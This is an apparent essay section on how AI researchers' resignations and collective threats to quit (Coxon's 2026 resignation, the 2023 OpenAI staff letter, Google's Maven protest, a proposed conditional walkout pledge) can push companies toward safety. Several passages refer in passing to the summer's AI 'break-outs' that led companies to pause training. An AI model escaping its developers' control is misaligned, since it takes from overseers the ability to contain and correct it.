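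Coxon's post reached an extraordinary number of people. Forlini (2026) put it at over 150 million views two days later. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignations over safety:

| Person | Company | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

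Politicians responded within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Benton had planned to eventually explain leaving Anthropic, but did so that week because of Coxon. In October Bengio quoted Coxon's account of the fatalism that kept colleagues in their jobs. He also reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just given speeches very similar to his own at the UN Security Council.

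We can't tell how much of this Coxon caused. Axios points out that OpenAI's leaders had given warnings only days earlier, and people were already worried about the summer's break-outs. Lichtenberg notes that American opinion had turned against data centres that spring, so the public was readier to listen. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. That can happen to true and false claims alike, so the size of the audience doesn't show that Coxon was right.

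Coxon and Hubinger probably helped each other. Coxon's resignation gave people a reason to pay attention, and Hubinger's reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Lichtenberg lists this support from inside among the real differences from earlier resignations. A company's critics may achieve the most when some of them leave and others back them from inside.

A researcher who resigns in the hope of a similar response should expect an audience closer to Sharma's, and should decide what to ask for. Forlini complained that Coxon did not tell people what to do about the danger. Coxon told TIME that he wanted, at a minimum, an agreement among the leading companies not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, which means using powerful AI models to speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic could not have granted that alone, and once Coxon had resigned, he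 could no longer bargain by threatening to leave.

Anthropic had not issued a corporate response when The Next Web wrote about the resignation the following day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models, though they had also paused some training to investigate the break-outs. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry, but slowing AI down would hardly raise their value.

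### Two group protests that got results

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November.

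Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints the letter, which sets a quit condition on unusually good terms for its signers. Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job in a new subsidiary that Altman would run, so signers could expect to keep their work, their colleagues and their boss. The directors could also meet the demand within hours by appointing two new directors, reinstating Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, and resigning.

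Signing also became safer as more people signed. Nearly 500 had signed when Neowin reported the letter, and by that evening hardly anyone was left to replace them. But investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

This is the most powerful threat to quit that AI staff have made so far, and its purpose was not safety. The staff complained, among other things, that the board had said that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Someone who wants a board to put safety ahead of the company's survival might have wanted directors like that. Employees can use a mass threat to quit to weaken oversight as easily as to strengthen it.

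Google's staff had made a more modest demand in their 2018 protest against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. They wanted Google to give up a single contract. They had no promise of jobs elsewhere, and most had signed a petition without offering to leave. But Google could meet their demand by letting the contract expire, and it did.

The protest got Google to withdraw from Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project without the company. Whether that counts as success depends on what the protesters wanted. Someone who refuses to help with drone strikes can be satisfied once their employer withdraws, but someone who wants to prevent the strikes has to worry about who takes over the work.

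### A pledge to walk out together

The May 2026 proposal would let researchers threaten to stop work without any of them risking their job alone. They would promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months, but only if enough people across the frontier companies made the same promise. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who voluntarily stopped work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

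A signer could stop without resigning, by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and refusing to do anything but safety research. Signers would give up much less this way than by quitting, and those who kept their jobs could threaten to stop again.

Suppose the threshold is 300 people. If 299 sign, nobody has to do anything. When one more signs, all 300 stop work, so nobody has to walk out first and hope that others follow.

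The organisers would have to choose the threshold carefully, which is one reason the proposal begins with a survey. People will be more willing to sign if they know they would have more company, but a higher threshold is also harder to reach. With invented numbers, a survey might find this:

| Threshold | People willing to sign | Does the walkout happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | No |
| 300 | 340 | Yes |
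| 600 | 450 | No |

A threshold of 100 fails because too few people feel safe in a group that small, and a threshold of 600 fails because too few are willing to walk out. Only the threshold of 300 works, and it has little margin for error. If one in five of the 340 signers stays at work, only 272 walk out. Some of those 272 signed because they expected at least 300 people to join them, so they might return to work, leaving the rest more exposed. Alex Turner had expected a group threat by Google's senior staff to fail in much the same way.

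It also matters how the signers are spread across companies. If 250 of the 340 worked at one company, that company would fall behind and its rivals would carry on. The proposal counts staff at seven companies, including xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and would publish a total for each company without naming it. This would help protect the signers, but they couldn't tell whether their main rival's staff had joined. Requiring a minimum from every company would solve that problem but make the threshold much harder to reach. One commenter estimated that the less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would also need people from xAI.

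The practical obstacles are at least as serious. Many researchers in the United States hold H-1B work visas, and if they lose their jobs they have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Employers could dismiss people for walking out, and some signers could not afford several months without pay. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing a job.

Someone would also have to check that signers worked at the companies, or outsiders could inflate the totals. The obvious way is to send a message to each signer's work address, but an employer may be able to see it. According to the proposal, every method probably carries some risk. A separate forum essay, on whether AI staff need something like a union, mentions an encrypted system for reporting sexual assault that contacts a lawyer only once enough people have named the same person. A pledge could similarly hide every name until it reached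 the threshold.

The same essay explains why an ordinary American union might not help. These unions bargain over pay and working conditions, not business strategy, and supervisors generally can't join. Employers can also permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands. The essay suggests staff could instead sign identical agreements to resign if their company crossed certain red lines, with a third party judging whether it had. The company would look for ways around the wording, as it might with any hard line.

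### What makes a threat work

These cases differ in how easily the employer could replace people, whether they had somewhere to go, whether the employer could grant the demand, and when they made it:

| Case | Ease of replacement | Outside offer | Demand | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Very hard | Microsoft jobs for everyone | Restore Altman, replace the board | While investors were also pressing for his return | Altman back in five days |
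| Google staff, 2018 | Easy for the few who threatened to leave | None arranged | Give up one contract | Before the contract ended | Google let it expire |
| Google staff, 2026 | Easy, except for a few leaders | None arranged | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | While the Pentagon was pressing every company | Google signed |
| Conditional pledge | Hard, if enough people sign | None arranged | Slow AI at every company | While companies still need human researchers | Nobody has tried it |

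The demand seems to matter more than the number of people making it. Google's staff succeeded in 2018, although most of them had only signed a petition, because Google could give them what they wanted without losing much. By 2026, a company that refused could have faced retaliation from the government, as Anthropic had found. No single company can slow the whole race, so people who demand that need signers at several companies or a government that will act.

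Microsoft's offer made the 2023 threat to leave OpenAI believable because staff could carry on with the same work. But if researchers left Anthropic over safety and a rival hired them to build the same models, AI development would continue without a pause. Researchers who want to slow it down need offers from organisations such as METR or LawZero, which have far fewer jobs. Some nonprofits can sponsor H-1B visas outside the annual limit, but they would need real work for possibly dozens of new hires at once.

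An individual researcher whose exit condition has been met can reasonably start by asking whether the employer could undo what it did. If the company has weakened an oversight body, the researcher can privately tell managers of their plan to give notice in two weeks unless the company restores it. They should set the date in advance and keep to it, since a second threat will be much less convincing than the first. An ultimatum to one company has little point if the researcher is leaving because the whole industry is moving too fast, as Coxon did.

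Researchers may not have this bargaining power for long. One participant in the pledge discussion suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on people, and the proposal's author agreed that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. The Chicago scientists who petitioned against using the atomic bomb in 1945 had already finished most of the work the army needed from them. If AI models take over most AI research, a mass resignation could have little effect on the companies' plans.
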